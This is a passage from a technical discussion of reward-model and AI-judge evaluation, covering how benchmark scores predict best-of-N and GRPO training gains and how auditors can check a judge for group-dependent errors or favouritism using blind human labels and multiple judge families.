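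Which reward model works better also depends on the model whose answers it judges. On 500 hard questions about photographs, Li and colleagues' smaller reward model chose correctly among an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 77.6% of the time, compared with 74.0% for their larger one. Among a 2-billion-parameter model's answers, the larger reward model did slightly better, at 76.2% compared with 74.2%. Each reward model's benchmark score was the same in both cases.

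Benchmarks may also test the wrong comparisons. Best-of-N selection and GRPO compare outputs from a single model, which tend to resemble each other. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the pictures came from different generators but 70.4% when they came from the same one. The second figure is more relevant to developers using these methods.

The image correlations all come from best-of-N selection, which optimizes against a reward less strongly than training does. For text, *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) compares benchmark scores with the results of both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and reports a high correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. When testing for individual users' preferences, it reports a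 closer link between the two than other benchmarks show.

*You Only Judge Once* offers a small test with images. Training a model with GRPO raised its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers, by 5.6 points when the reward model compared answers together and by 1.2 points when it scored them separately. The reward model that compared answers had also scored higher on the reward benchmarks, but two reward models are too few to establish a correlation between benchmark scores and training gains.

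### Checks that make an audit more credible

The most useful check is to have people label a sample without knowing which model produced each output. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the judge's errors for each group separately. In the example with groups A and B, people who checked 200 correct descriptions per group would find about 10 false alarms for A and 30 for B, a clear difference. With 20 per group, they would find about 1 and 3, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The auditor can then put the estimated error rates into the formula for $p$, which brings both groups back to 20%.

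Human labels also have limits. Hu and colleagues discarded about half of the generation pairs they collected, partly because annotators disagreed or had no clear preference. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 95.6%, but that figure covers only cases where people mostly agree.

Using judges from several model families also helps, provided the auditor leaves out any family that wrote the answers being judged, the reference answers or the training data. The auditor should report each judge's result as well as the average. Favouritism is a likely explanation for a difference that appears with only one judge, but even a difference that appears with all of them may come from a shared fault, such as the preference for answers with images.

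Finally, the auditor can repeat the analysis on only the cases where people and the judge agree. In the first example, this removes the judge's false alarms and leaves 960 descriptions for group A and 880 for group B, with 200 real errors in each. The error rates become 20.8% and 22.7%, so the false gap shrinks from 8 points to 1.9. Some of the gap remains because the check discards more correct descriptions from B than from A. The auditor should therefore also report how many cases each group lost.
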